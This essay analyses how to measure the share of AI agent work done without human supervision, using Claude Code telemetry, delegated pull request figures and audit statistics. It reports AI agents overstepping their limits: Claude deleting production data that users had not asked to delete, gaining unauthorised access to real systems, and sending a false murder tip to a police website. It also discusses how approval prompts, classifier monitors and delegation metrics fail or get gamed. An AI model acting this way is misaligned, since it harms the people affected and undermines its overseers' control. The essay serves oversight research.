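
The size of that minority depends partly on how often Claude answered "not inferable", which it could do when the context was too thin. Suppose it gave that answer for 10 percent of calls. If 73 percent is a share of all calls, then 17 percent had no human involved. If Anthropic excluded the undecided calls before calculating the 73 percent, then about 24 percent of all calls had no human involved. Anthropic's wording suggests a share of all calls, in which case the remaining 27 percent includes any undecided calls as well as those without a human.

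The same classifier error might account for some of the 20-point gap between simple and complex tasks. Sorting or moderating a message is a simple task that involves human text, so the classifier may falsely detect a supervisor more often in simple calls. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish its hand-checked results separately for each level of complexity.

### Closer monitoring, harder tasks or different settings

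Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users move from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them. Anthropic uses this finding to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action, which it says create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. But it also names two other explanations for the data.

Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. People interrupt more on complex tasks, so the interruption rate would then rise with experience even if nobody watched more closely. Comparing new and experienced users on equally complex work would test this, but the published curves do not separate experience from task complexity. In Anthropic's later study of expertise, among sessions with the same type of work and similar estimated value, each step up in the user's rated expertise went with about 9 percent more actions per prompt. More capable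 users therefore seem to allow longer runs on comparable tasks. This supports the idea that experienced users grant more independence, but it is not evidence that they monitor more closely, and expertise in a subject is not the same as experience with Claude Code.

The other explanation for the rise in auto-approve is that the product originally asked before each action by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how repeated approvals lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Some of the rise may therefore come from users who had always wanted fewer prompts and eventually found the setting. Some may also reflect which users stay rather than changes in how individuals behave, since anyone who reached 750 sessions within five months of signing up is an unusually heavy user.

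The default also affects how to interpret the interruption rate. Users on auto-approve have no prompts to reject, so they can object only by interrupting. Interruptions may therefore replace rejections without users becoming more vigilant. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject about 3 percent of permission prompts. Someone who sees five prompts in a turn and rejects each with that probability would object in about 14 percent of turns, so an interruption rate of 9 percent would mean users object less often. The five prompts are an assumption, and the calculation fails if Anthropic already counts rejections as interruptions. But it shows why rejections and interruptions need to be added together before concluding that experienced users intervene more.

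Surveys can capture supervision that telemetry misses, because people can report that they watched. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57 percent said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. However, the study found no sign that developers who grant more autonomy compensate with closer checks elsewhere. It compared autonomy in 11 development activities with approval habits for seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave agents more autonomy more often approved actions without close review, and none of the other combinations showed a significant link in the opposite direction. Greater autonomy was also not associated with greater use of safeguards such as restricted access.

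In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, 40.2 percent of survey respondents reported letting the agent run with little active monitoring. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and Wu and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample. Still, the surveys suggest that an auto-approve count does not distinguish people who watch instead of approving from people who do neither. The evidence supports Anthropic's cautious claim that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight", but not the stronger claim that monitoring generally replaces approval.

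### Approvals that nobody considers

An approval is good evidence of supervision only if the user might have refused. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone is little evidence of how closely they supervise, because most prompts are for harmless commands. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt partway through a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after testers had seen 50 or more prompts.

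The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary developer. Anthropic also published the result to support a product decision. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over the session, and Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness among working developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing code does not prevent an agent from running a command that deletes something outside it.

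Counting approvals overstates supervision unless the analyst also measures their quality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measures including how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject the agent's proposals, and whether they catch material errors in harmless test proposals. Usage logs can already supply some of this evidence. Response times should be interpreted according to the action under review, because two seconds is long enough to approve a file listing but too short to consider deleting a database.

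People appear to think harder about plans than about commands. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Baumann and colleagues saw the same tendency in their public sessions, where the tool call Claude uses to finish a plan made up only 0.1 percent of all calls but was the last call before 14.7 percent of interruptions. A measure of supervision that counts approving a plan the same as allowing Claude to list a folder loses most of this information.

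The distinction has become more important because Claude Code no longer asks most new users to approve individual actions. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode a classifier allows or blocks each tool call, and users see a prompt only when Claude asks for approval or when the classifier has blocked so many calls that manual approval resumes. The change may well make users safer, since in the experiment the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. But a rise in unprompted sessions after August is weak evidence of greater trust among users, and an "accept" in the log is now more likely to come from software. Rejected plans, answers to the agent's questions, interruptions and corrections in the next message still come from people.

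## Counting finished work that no person steered

Prompts, approvals and interruptions are all interactions between a person and an agent, and a product update can change how often they occur, as auto mode did for permission prompts in Claude Code. Another approach is to take finished work, usually changes to a company's own code, and estimate how much of it no person steered.

A change that a team has merged, or added to its shared code, is a piece of work that somebody wanted enough to keep. It is the same unit whether the developer used a chat site, a coding agent or no AI. A usage log leaves out work done without AI, so it might show that people fully delegate 40 percent of their agent sessions, but not whether those sessions account for most of the firm's work or hardly any of it. A code repository also holds the hand-written changes, so it can supply the total needed to calculate that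 share.

### What a change's history records

On most software teams, a change reaches the shared code through a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can comment on, edit, accept or reject. The hosting site stores the author and time of every commit, the comments and reviews, and the name of whoever merged the proposal. In the invoice case, this history would include the colleague's acceptance, which the agent's log doesn't. It would also identify the agent as the author, unless the agent committed under the developer's name.

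Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology used such histories to sort 25,264 pull requests that coding agents made between May and July 2025. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes the results. In 78.9 percent of cases, a single developer read the agent's code, made any needed fixes and merged it. Including cases where one person reviewed the code without changing it brings the total close to nine in ten, so those cases make up roughly a tenth of the pull requests. They are the most likely candidates for fully delegated work in the data, although a person reviewed all of them.

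About a fifth of the agents' proposals did not merge during the study period. Counting only merged changes leaves these proposals out, but including them all would count some work that nobody wanted.

The bigger limitation is that a pull request's history begins when someone opens it. If the developer had stopped the agent halfway through the invoice fix and told it to use a different date library, the final commit would look the same as if the agent had chosen that library itself. Detecting this kind of steering requires matching the change to the session that produced it, which Baumann and colleagues could do unambiguously for fewer than half of their sessions. A strict reading of the history can also undercount unsteered work, because a reviewer who corrects one typo in a 2,000-line change has contributed to it.

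### Google DeepMind's delegated pull requests

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a delegated share for its own code in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanied the release of a new flagship model in October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that the report includes a new assessment of how far the laboratory has automated its own machine-learning research.

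*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises figures from DeepMind's assessment. The share of pull requests that staff fully delegated to an agent rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. About 88 percent of changes still needed human work. AI wrote more than 75 percent of production code, the code that runs in working systems, and a person checks every change before release. DeepMind writes that some components of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved", and it found no significant speed-up of the research as a whole.

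The 88 percent is almost certainly just 100 minus 11.9, so it isn't separate evidence of human involvement. iXBT describes these as changes that require human edits, but a remainder would also include changes where a person redirected the agent without editing anything, and changes that a person wrote from scratch.

iXBT does not explain how DeepMind decided that a pull request was fully delegated, or whether a fixed rule or a model applied the label. It describes the assessment as based on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, but a figure as precise as 11.9 percent presumably came from records. The method matters because each option has its own blind spot. A rule might require that the agent wrote every commit and that no reviewer asked for changes. Such a rule is cheap and gives the same answer every time, but it would count the invoice fix with the developer's mid-session correction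 as fully delegated. A model that reads the whole session could catch the correction, at the price of the errors that language models make when they classify text. With shares this small, even a low error rate could matter a great deal.

The rise could also have more than one explanation, even if every label is right. Suppose DeepMind merged 1,000 pull requests in April, of which 75 were fully delegated. If agents then added 50 pull requests for small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, the delegated share would be 125 out of 1,050, or 11.9 percent. The other 925 would be unchanged, and people would still steer all the work they steered before. The share would also rise if agents started to split one job into several pull requests. Publishing the number of pull requests in each group alongside the percentage would help readers distinguish an increase in small jobs from a handover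 of existing work.

### Written by AI, fully delegated and unreviewed

DeepMind's figures may look contradictory at first, since AI writes three quarters of the code but only about one pull request in eight is fully delegated. They describe different things. The following invented set of 100 pull requests, each 100 lines long, comes very close to all of them:

| How the work was done | Pull requests | Lines written by AI | Did a person steer or contribute? | Did a person review it before release? |
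|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent did the whole task | 12 | 1,200 of 1,200 | No | Yes |
| Agent wrote most of it under direction | 70 | 6,300 of 7,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Person wrote it | 18 | 0 of 1,800 | Yes | Yes |

AI wrote 75 percent of the lines, 12 percent of the pull requests were fully delegated, and none went out unreviewed. If the team stopped reviewing delegated changes, the unreviewed share of pull requests would rise from zero to 12 percent and the other two figures would stay the same. If engineers instead let agents write the remaining 700 human-written lines in the middle row, but directed them as closely as before, the AI-written share would rise to 82 percent and the delegated share would stay at 12 percent.

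Even if the true unreviewed share of the code were zero, actions outside the code, such as deleting the build folder in the invoice case, could still have gone unreviewed.

### What "90 percent of the code" can mean

Companies most often publish the share of code written by AI, but they count it in different ways. AI wrote 25 percent of new code across Google in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* (2026). TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* (2026) compares this with Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's estimate that AI wrote 20 to 30 percent of the code in "some projects". Meta aimed for 55 percent of code changes in certain groups to be "agent-assisted", which could presumably include changes where an agent wrote only a few lines.

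Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. About seven months later, he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) that his claim about Anthropic was probably false on the most natural reading.

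Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote around 90 percent of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams, but about 50 percent across the company. If the count included all code that was even slightly useful, such as scripts run once and thrown away, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50. The same company could therefore truthfully report either figure for the same month. The estimates rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check them, but whatever the exact numbers were, the share depends on which teams and which code are counted.

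Redwood Research prefers to count code from the kind of work that employees do or might have done, probably measured by what they commit. This excludes code that models produce during training, and probably one-off scripts too. It includes code that nobody would have written without AI, as long as an employee might plausibly have written it. Including that code makes the AI-written share a poor guide to how much work AI has taken over. An engineer who writes 1,000 lines a month by hand might ask an agent for another 9,000 lines of web pages for browsing experiment results. The AI-written share is then 90 percent, although the engineer still does all of the original work. Redwood makes the same point about low-value code that takes little effort to produce, but still considers the share of merged lines worth tracking because it has some predictive value and is easier to measure than productivity.

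Redwood also asked Anthropic to publish an official number and explain what it included. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) does much of this. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the lines that Anthropic merged into production, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's launch in February 2025. According to a footnote, leaders' public estimates of 90 percent or more also count scripts and experimental code. Anthropic calls its 80 percent figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines were generated automatically rather than written by hand.

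Another of Anthropic's figures suggests that people hand-write much less than a fifth of its merged code. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a fifth of that code were hand-written, the engineer would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand each day as they merged in total per day in 2024. That is unlikely, given that one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. The comparison is rough, since a typical engineer may not match the company-wide average.

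The 80 percent figure still does not measure autonomy. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing the code that Claude writes, so people are steering that work.

### Pichai's objection

In an interview that Mint reported in October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued that the share of code written by AI is no longer meaningful because AI now influences nearly every line the company ships. Google looks instead at what engineers get done. In the four weeks after it launched Argon, engineers submitted 30 percent more changes and reversed about a third fewer. Mint cautions that these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from AI or whether it will last.

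Pichai's objection to the AI-written share is right, but it doesn't apply to the delegated share. Once AI contributes to almost everything, deciding which lines it "wrote" becomes arbitrary, and we would learn little about how engineers work from a rise from 90 to 95 percent. The delegated share measures how much finished work no person steered. It distinguishes an engineer who asks for a change and accepts the result from one who redirects the agent six times, even if AI typed every line in both cases. DeepMind's delegated share is 11.9 percent, so it can still rise substantially.

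The measures that Google now prefers don't replace a count of fully delegated changes. A count of submitted changes measures volume, and reversals measure quality, but neither shows whether a person steered the work. All three would be more useful together. For example, if engineers reversed fully delegated changes more often than human-assisted ones, that would suggest they were delegating work that agents could not yet do reliably, or reviewing it too lightly.

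### All tasks, or only the tasks handed over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) instead measures delegation by estimating how often agents completed, without human help, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

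It is tempting to compare the 46 percent with DeepMind's 11.9 and conclude that OpenAI has automated four times as much of its work. But OpenAI's denominator is the tasks that researchers tried to delegate, whereas DeepMind's appears to be all pull requests, including those no agent touched. The two kinds of figure are related by a simple product:

automated share of all tasks = share of tasks handed to agents × share of those that agents finish unaided

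Suppose a research group has 400 tasks each month that take two to four hours each. In the first month, researchers hand 100 of them to agents, which finish 46 unaided. The success rate is 46 percent, and the automated share of all tasks is 11.5 percent. By the next month, the researchers have learned what agents are bad at, so they hand over only 50 tasks, and agents finish 30. The success rate rises to 60 percent, while the automated share falls to 7.5 percent. Both figures are correct, but the automated share is the one that measures how much of the group's work gets done without human steering.

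OpenAI warned that part of its improvement may reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded without help at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35 percent of those that involved launching them and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), lists monitoring, the task at which agents did best, among the uses that had grown notably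 by August.

According to the September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", a model that can investigate before it answers, to decide whether each task had succeeded, and dropped tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November estimates use the same method, their denominator leaves out some of the tasks that researchers handed over. Suppose the outcome was unclear for a third of the tasks handed over. A success rate of 46 percent among the rest would then mean that between 31 and 64 percent of all the tasks succeeded, depending on how many of the unclear ones did.

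A success rate can count all successful tasks or only those completed without human intervention. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so counting only the unaided ones would cut the success rate for tasks of that length by more than half. The November figures refer to tasks that agents completed on their own, so they are not directly comparable with September's success rates.

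Merged code has an advantage over this kind of estimate because somebody decided to accept it. A classifier may mark a task as successful when it isn't, and TechRadar notes that work that seems complete can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. But OpenAI's measure includes failed attempts and work that never becomes a code change, such as watching a training run overnight, which a count of merged changes leaves out.

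Anthropic has a similar measure for sessions in Claude Code. A Claude model marks a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. Anthropic reports that, by this standard, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026. This figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46 percent because Anthropic groups sessions by how open-ended the problem is, OpenAI groups tasks by how long a person would need, and each company uses its own judge.

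Code changes and tasks vary greatly in size, but a count gives a five-minute fix the same weight as a two-day investigation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) addresses this with an index of how much AI research and development is done by AI. The index weights each task by human working time, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) explains, and relies partly on ratings by Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) adds that Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other work records, so it can include work that produces no code.

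By this index, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, so some of the 26 percent is probably human-assisted. Anthropic found no work at the next level, where the AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no human involvement. Full delegation, in which a person may still set the goal and review the result, falls between these two levels. The index therefore implies only that between zero and 26 percent of Anthropic's research work, measured in human working time, was fully delegated.

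## The case that logs cannot show whether anyone reviewed the work

An agent's usage log records what people do only when they type or click. It therefore looks the same whether an engineer reviewed the agent's code, found nothing wrong and made no comment, or never opened the file. So sceptics doubt that any analysis of logs can measure oversight, whether it labels conversations, counts approvals or starts from finished work.

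Even strong supporters of log analysis accept part of this case. Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can evaluate agents credibly without reading their logs, but they don't claim that logs are enough. They are also writing about benchmarks, where the evaluator sets the task and controls the computer the agent works on. Once a company deploys an agent, much of what matters happens on other people's systems.

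### Review that happens later and elsewhere

Some teams keep people out of the session and have them check the finished work. Anthropic describes a team at Adobe whose agents build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, then hand engineers finished pull requests to review. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has their pull requests ready for review by morning. A classifier would rightly label much of this work fully delegated, even though people review it afterward.

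Claude Code's auto mode also relies on later review. The agent can edit files inside the project folder without a check by the classifier that vets riskier actions, partly because people can review those edits through version control, which stores the project's history. By design, the agent's log doesn't show a check on these edits.

This is a good reason not to treat a missing record of review as neglect, but it doesn't justify assuming that the review took place, since people don't always review the changes they can. The argument is also weak for actions that take effect at once. Adobe's engineers can reject a page with the wrong price, but nobody can take back an email that a customer has already read. To prevent harm from an irreversible action, a person has to check it beforehand, and that check is more likely to appear in the log. An agent that sends hundreds of emails with no sign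 of prior approval therefore deserves investigation, even if someone reads them all the next day.

### Approvals given by reflex

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, took this as evidence that human approval is "a formality that users power through". The August figure is higher, at 97 percent.

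The approval rate alone can't establish that. A refusal requires a user who considers the prompt and then objects to it, so, assuming nobody refuses without thinking:

share of prompts refused = share considered × share of those considered that users refuse

Users refused 7 percent of the prompts. They may have considered every prompt and objected to 7 percent, or considered only 14 percent and objected to half of those. The log records the refusals but not how many prompts users considered, so the 93 percent approval rate shows only that they considered at least 7 percent.

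Two findings from Anthropic give the sceptics better evidence. In its experiment with planted commands, testers refused fewer than one dangerous command in seven. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. Because these are shares of flagged sessions only, and people who keep manual approval may work on more delicate systems, the gap may not be entirely due to careless approval. Still, manual approval did not stop all of these actions.

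A considered approval can also fail to cover what the agent did next. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real actions by Claude that went beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17 percent through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR", which the classifier treated as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anyone who labels logs afterwards has to make the same judgement about what the user agreed to.

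Planted test prompts can measure people's attention, which the approval rate can't. A recorded approval would be a weak check, but better than none, even if ordinary users did no better than Anthropic's testers.

### Split requests and hidden tests

Suppose an agent drafts a contract in one API request, a lawyer rewrites two clauses in the customer's own software, and the agent sends the contract in a second request. Anyone who saw the whole task would call it human-assisted, but Anthropic sees each request separately and might find no evidence in either that a lawyer was involved.

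A classifier can also overstate human involvement. Requests often include the conversation so far, so one instruction at the start of a job may reappear in the context of 40 later tool calls. The classifier could label a person as "involved" in all 40, even though that person left after the first.

Tests also distort the measurement, because developers often run agents unattended on made-up tasks and the supplier can't always tell these from real work. Suppose a fifth of tool calls were tests, and 90 percent of the tests and 20 percent of the real calls ran without a person. The overall unattended share would then be 34 percent, 14 percentage points higher than the share for real calls, even if the classifier made no mistakes.

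These problems are serious for figures that a model supplier publishes about all its customers, but much less serious for a firm that monitors its own agents, because the firm knows which requests belong to the same job and can label its tests. Customers could pass this information to the supplier with each request. Anthropic calls for research across the industry on linking requests while protecting privacy.

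### Rare events and the rule of three

An average can look reassuring even when a few unreviewed actions do most of the harm. Checking a random sample by hand helps less than it seems to, because the sample can easily miss those few actions.

Suppose an auditor examines 3,000 randomly chosen tool calls and finds no harmful unreviewed action. If a fraction p of all calls are harmful and unreviewed, the chance of finding none in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

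(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 3,000 calls, the bound is 0.1 percent, or one call in 1,000. A company whose agents make a million tool calls a day could therefore have 1,000 harmful unreviewed actions a day, and there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that the audit found none of them. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would have to check three million calls.

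Even this bound assumes that the auditor recognises every case. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the bound rises to 0.2 percent. The calls must also be independent. If all 3,000 came from 30 long sessions, and people supervised each session either throughout or not at all, the auditor would in effect have checked 30 items, and the bound would be close to 10 percent.

Serious incidents can be much rarer than one in 1,000. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A wider scan found a fourth, from January 2026. If each of the first three incidents was confined to one transcript, a random audit of 3,000 transcripts from the original set would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of them.

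Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a milder group of cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, including some sites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, but one went unnoticed for more than two months. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

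The tip did no damage, because the site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in the website's records. A record of the action had therefore existed all along. Claude had been carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, so an analyst who removed tests from the data to get a cleaner average would have removed this case too.

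The sceptics are right that the automated share provides almost no information about events this rare. But the scan of transcripts found real incidents, which is evidence against the view that logs are useless for oversight. A company needs to run such a search separately from its estimate of the automated share, even if that share is low.

### When the share becomes a target

Suppose a team's agents complete 1,000 tasks a month, 400 of them fully delegated, and its managers limit the fully delegated share to 30 percent. The team could meet the limit by supervising more of the work, or by making the agent stop once in each of 150 delegated tasks and ask the user to choose between two nearly identical plans. If the user picks the first plan each time, those tasks count as human-assisted and the fully delegated share falls from 40 to 25 percent, even though nobody is supervising the work more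 closely. A better classifier wouldn't solve this, because the user did make a decision, though a trivial one.

A team under pressure to show how much it has automated could remove useful questions so that more tasks count as fully delegated.

The example is invented, but many Claude Code users have cut back on approval steps they found tedious. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. As far as Anthropic reports, none of these people were trying to improve a statistic. The prompts were interrupting their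 work, which suggests that if a step were added only to satisfy a target, people would soon approve it by reflex or use a setting to automate it.

One defence is to count a human step only if it could have changed the work. If users choose the first plan 99 percent of the time, and do so in two seconds, an analyst can reasonably treat those tasks as fully delegated. A determined team could still get around that rule, for example by varying the order of the plans, but faking a useful contribution takes more effort than adding a click. Figures from before anyone set a target are also less vulnerable to manipulation, so companies should collect them early.

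This argument is about how people treat a measure once something depends on it, and it applies equally to code-review records and surveys. It is a reason not to rely on any one number.

### What would narrow the gap

For software, the most useful step is probably to join usage logs to code-review records. Baumann and colleagues found that matching code to sessions afterwards often fails, but an agent could write its session identifier into every pull request it opens. The analyst would then know who reviewed each change, when, and what they said.

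Suppose the joined records cover 100 fully delegated changes. Colleagues commented on or edited 60 of them, accepted 25 without comment after at least ten minutes, accepted 10 within 30 seconds, and never looked at the remaining 5. All 100 may look alike in the agents' logs, so the share that went without meaningful review could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent. The review records narrow that range to between 5 and 40 percent, depending on which silent acceptances count as meaningful review. Actions outside the code, such as refunds and emails, would need a similar link to help-desk or mail records.

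Random audits can cover work that leaves no such record. An auditor could pick sessions at random and, within a day, ask the people responsible what they checked and look for supporting evidence. About 400 sessions would be enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share of sessions that someone reviewed, if people answer accurately.

For serious but uncommon actions, the auditor should sample from the risky group directly. Anthropic's sample of about a million API tool calls contained roughly 8,000 that appeared irreversible, so a random 3,000 calls from the whole sample would include only about 24 of these. Even if all 24 had been reviewed, as many as 12 percent of the irreversible actions, nearly 1,000, could have gone unreviewed. If the auditor drew all 3,000 calls from the irreversible group and found that every one had been reviewed, that upper bound would fall to 0.1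 percent, or about eight actions, for the same amount of work. However, the auditor depends on a classifier to find the irreversible actions, and any that it misses never enter the audit.

User surveys can reach the engineer on the train, who leaves no record. They would be more informative if they asked about a particular session soon after it ended, since "Did you read this result before you used it?" is easier to answer honestly than a question about general habits. Companies could check some answers against other records, such as those showing whether the user ever opened the file.

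These checks are more convincing when somebody outside the company can repeat them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, set a useful precedent when it tested Anthropic's auto mode classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12 to 7 percent. An outside auditor could keep a private validation set for labels of delegation and review, so that a company couldn't adjust its classifier to suit the test.

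Outsiders could also inspect the software around the model. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose scoring an agent's orchestration code for the agent's potential impact and the oversight built into it. This code connects the model to its tools and controls what runs when. They demonstrate the method on selected applications and on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. Code can't show whether a person paid attention, but if an agent's code never waits for anyone before it sends an email, an auditor can be fairly sure that nobody approves the emails one by one, even if the log is full of messages from people.

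## How classifier error changes the measured share

Even when a log contains the evidence, a classifier can misread it. It may overlook the one message in which a user redirected the agent, or mistake a pasted error report for a change of plan. These mistakes usually don't cancel out, even across a million sessions, and labelling more sessions doesn't fix that. Their effect on the measured automated share depends on the classifier's two error rates and the true share.

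### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a company's agents ran 1,000 sessions, of which 200 were in fact fully delegated. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80, so it correctly labels 160 of those 200. Its specificity is 0.95, so it mislabels 5 percent of the 800 human-assisted sessions, or 40, as fully delegated.

| | Labelled fully delegated | Labelled human-assisted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
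| Truly fully delegated | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Truly human-assisted | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The measured share is 200 out of 1,000, or 20 percent. This matches the true share even though the classifier got 80 sessions wrong, because the 40 misses happen to equal the 40 false alarms.

At any other true share they would not be equal. Let p be the true automated share, q the measured share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The classifier applies the label "fully delegated" to a fraction Se of the delegated sessions and, wrongly, to a fraction 1 − Sp of the rest:

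q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

| True share | Correctly labelled | False alarms | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 16% | 4% | 20% |
| 40% | 32% | 3% | 35% |

The same classifier overstates the share of fully delegated sessions when that share is low and understates it when it is high. When few sessions are fully delegated, there are many human-assisted ones to mislabel, so false alarms outnumber misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the share at which the error changes sign as (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Here that is 0.05/0.25, or 20 percent. The paper studies language models that grade other models' answers as correct or incorrect, but the algebra is the same for any two labels.

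Collecting the terms in p shows what happens to a trend:

q = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·p

The measured share rises in a straight line with the true share, starting at 5 percent with a slope of 0.75. The company would measure 5 percent if nobody delegated anything and 80 percent if everyone delegated everything. A true rise of ten points would appear as a rise of 7.5 points.

### Recovering the true share

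If the error rates are known, the equation can be solved for p:

p = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A measured share of 35 percent gives a corrected share of (0.35 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.30/0.75, or 40 percent. The corrected share is negative when the measured share is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate. Analysts usually report a negative result as zero, but it is also a reason to suspect the assumed error rates.

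Both rates have to come from a validation set. A single accuracy figure can't replace them because it doesn't show which categories were confused. Handa and colleagues judged that 90.7 percent of their labels were the best available, and they measured an automation share of 43 percent. If every wrong label had marked augmentation as automation, the true share would be about 34 percent, and if every error had gone the other way, it would be about 52 percent. Mistaking one kind of automation for another would not change the share.

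Precision, the fraction of "fully delegated" labels that are correct, is no substitute either, because it changes with the true share. In the example, the same classifier has a precision of 64 percent when a tenth of sessions are fully delegated, 80 percent when a fifth are, and 91 percent when two fifths are.

### A few hundred hand labels set the margin of error

The corrected share depends on three measured quantities, and each has its own sampling error. The measured share q comes from n logs, the specificity from m₀ human-assisted validation items and the sensitivity from m₁ fully delegated ones. Write J for Se + Sp − 1. Differentiating the correction shows that a small error in q moves the corrected share by 1/J times as much. An error in Sp moves it by (1 − p)/J times as much, and an error in Se by −p/J. The sampling variance of a proportion x measured on k items is x(1 − x)/k. Squaring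 the three multipliers and adding the results gives

variance of the corrected share ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/J²

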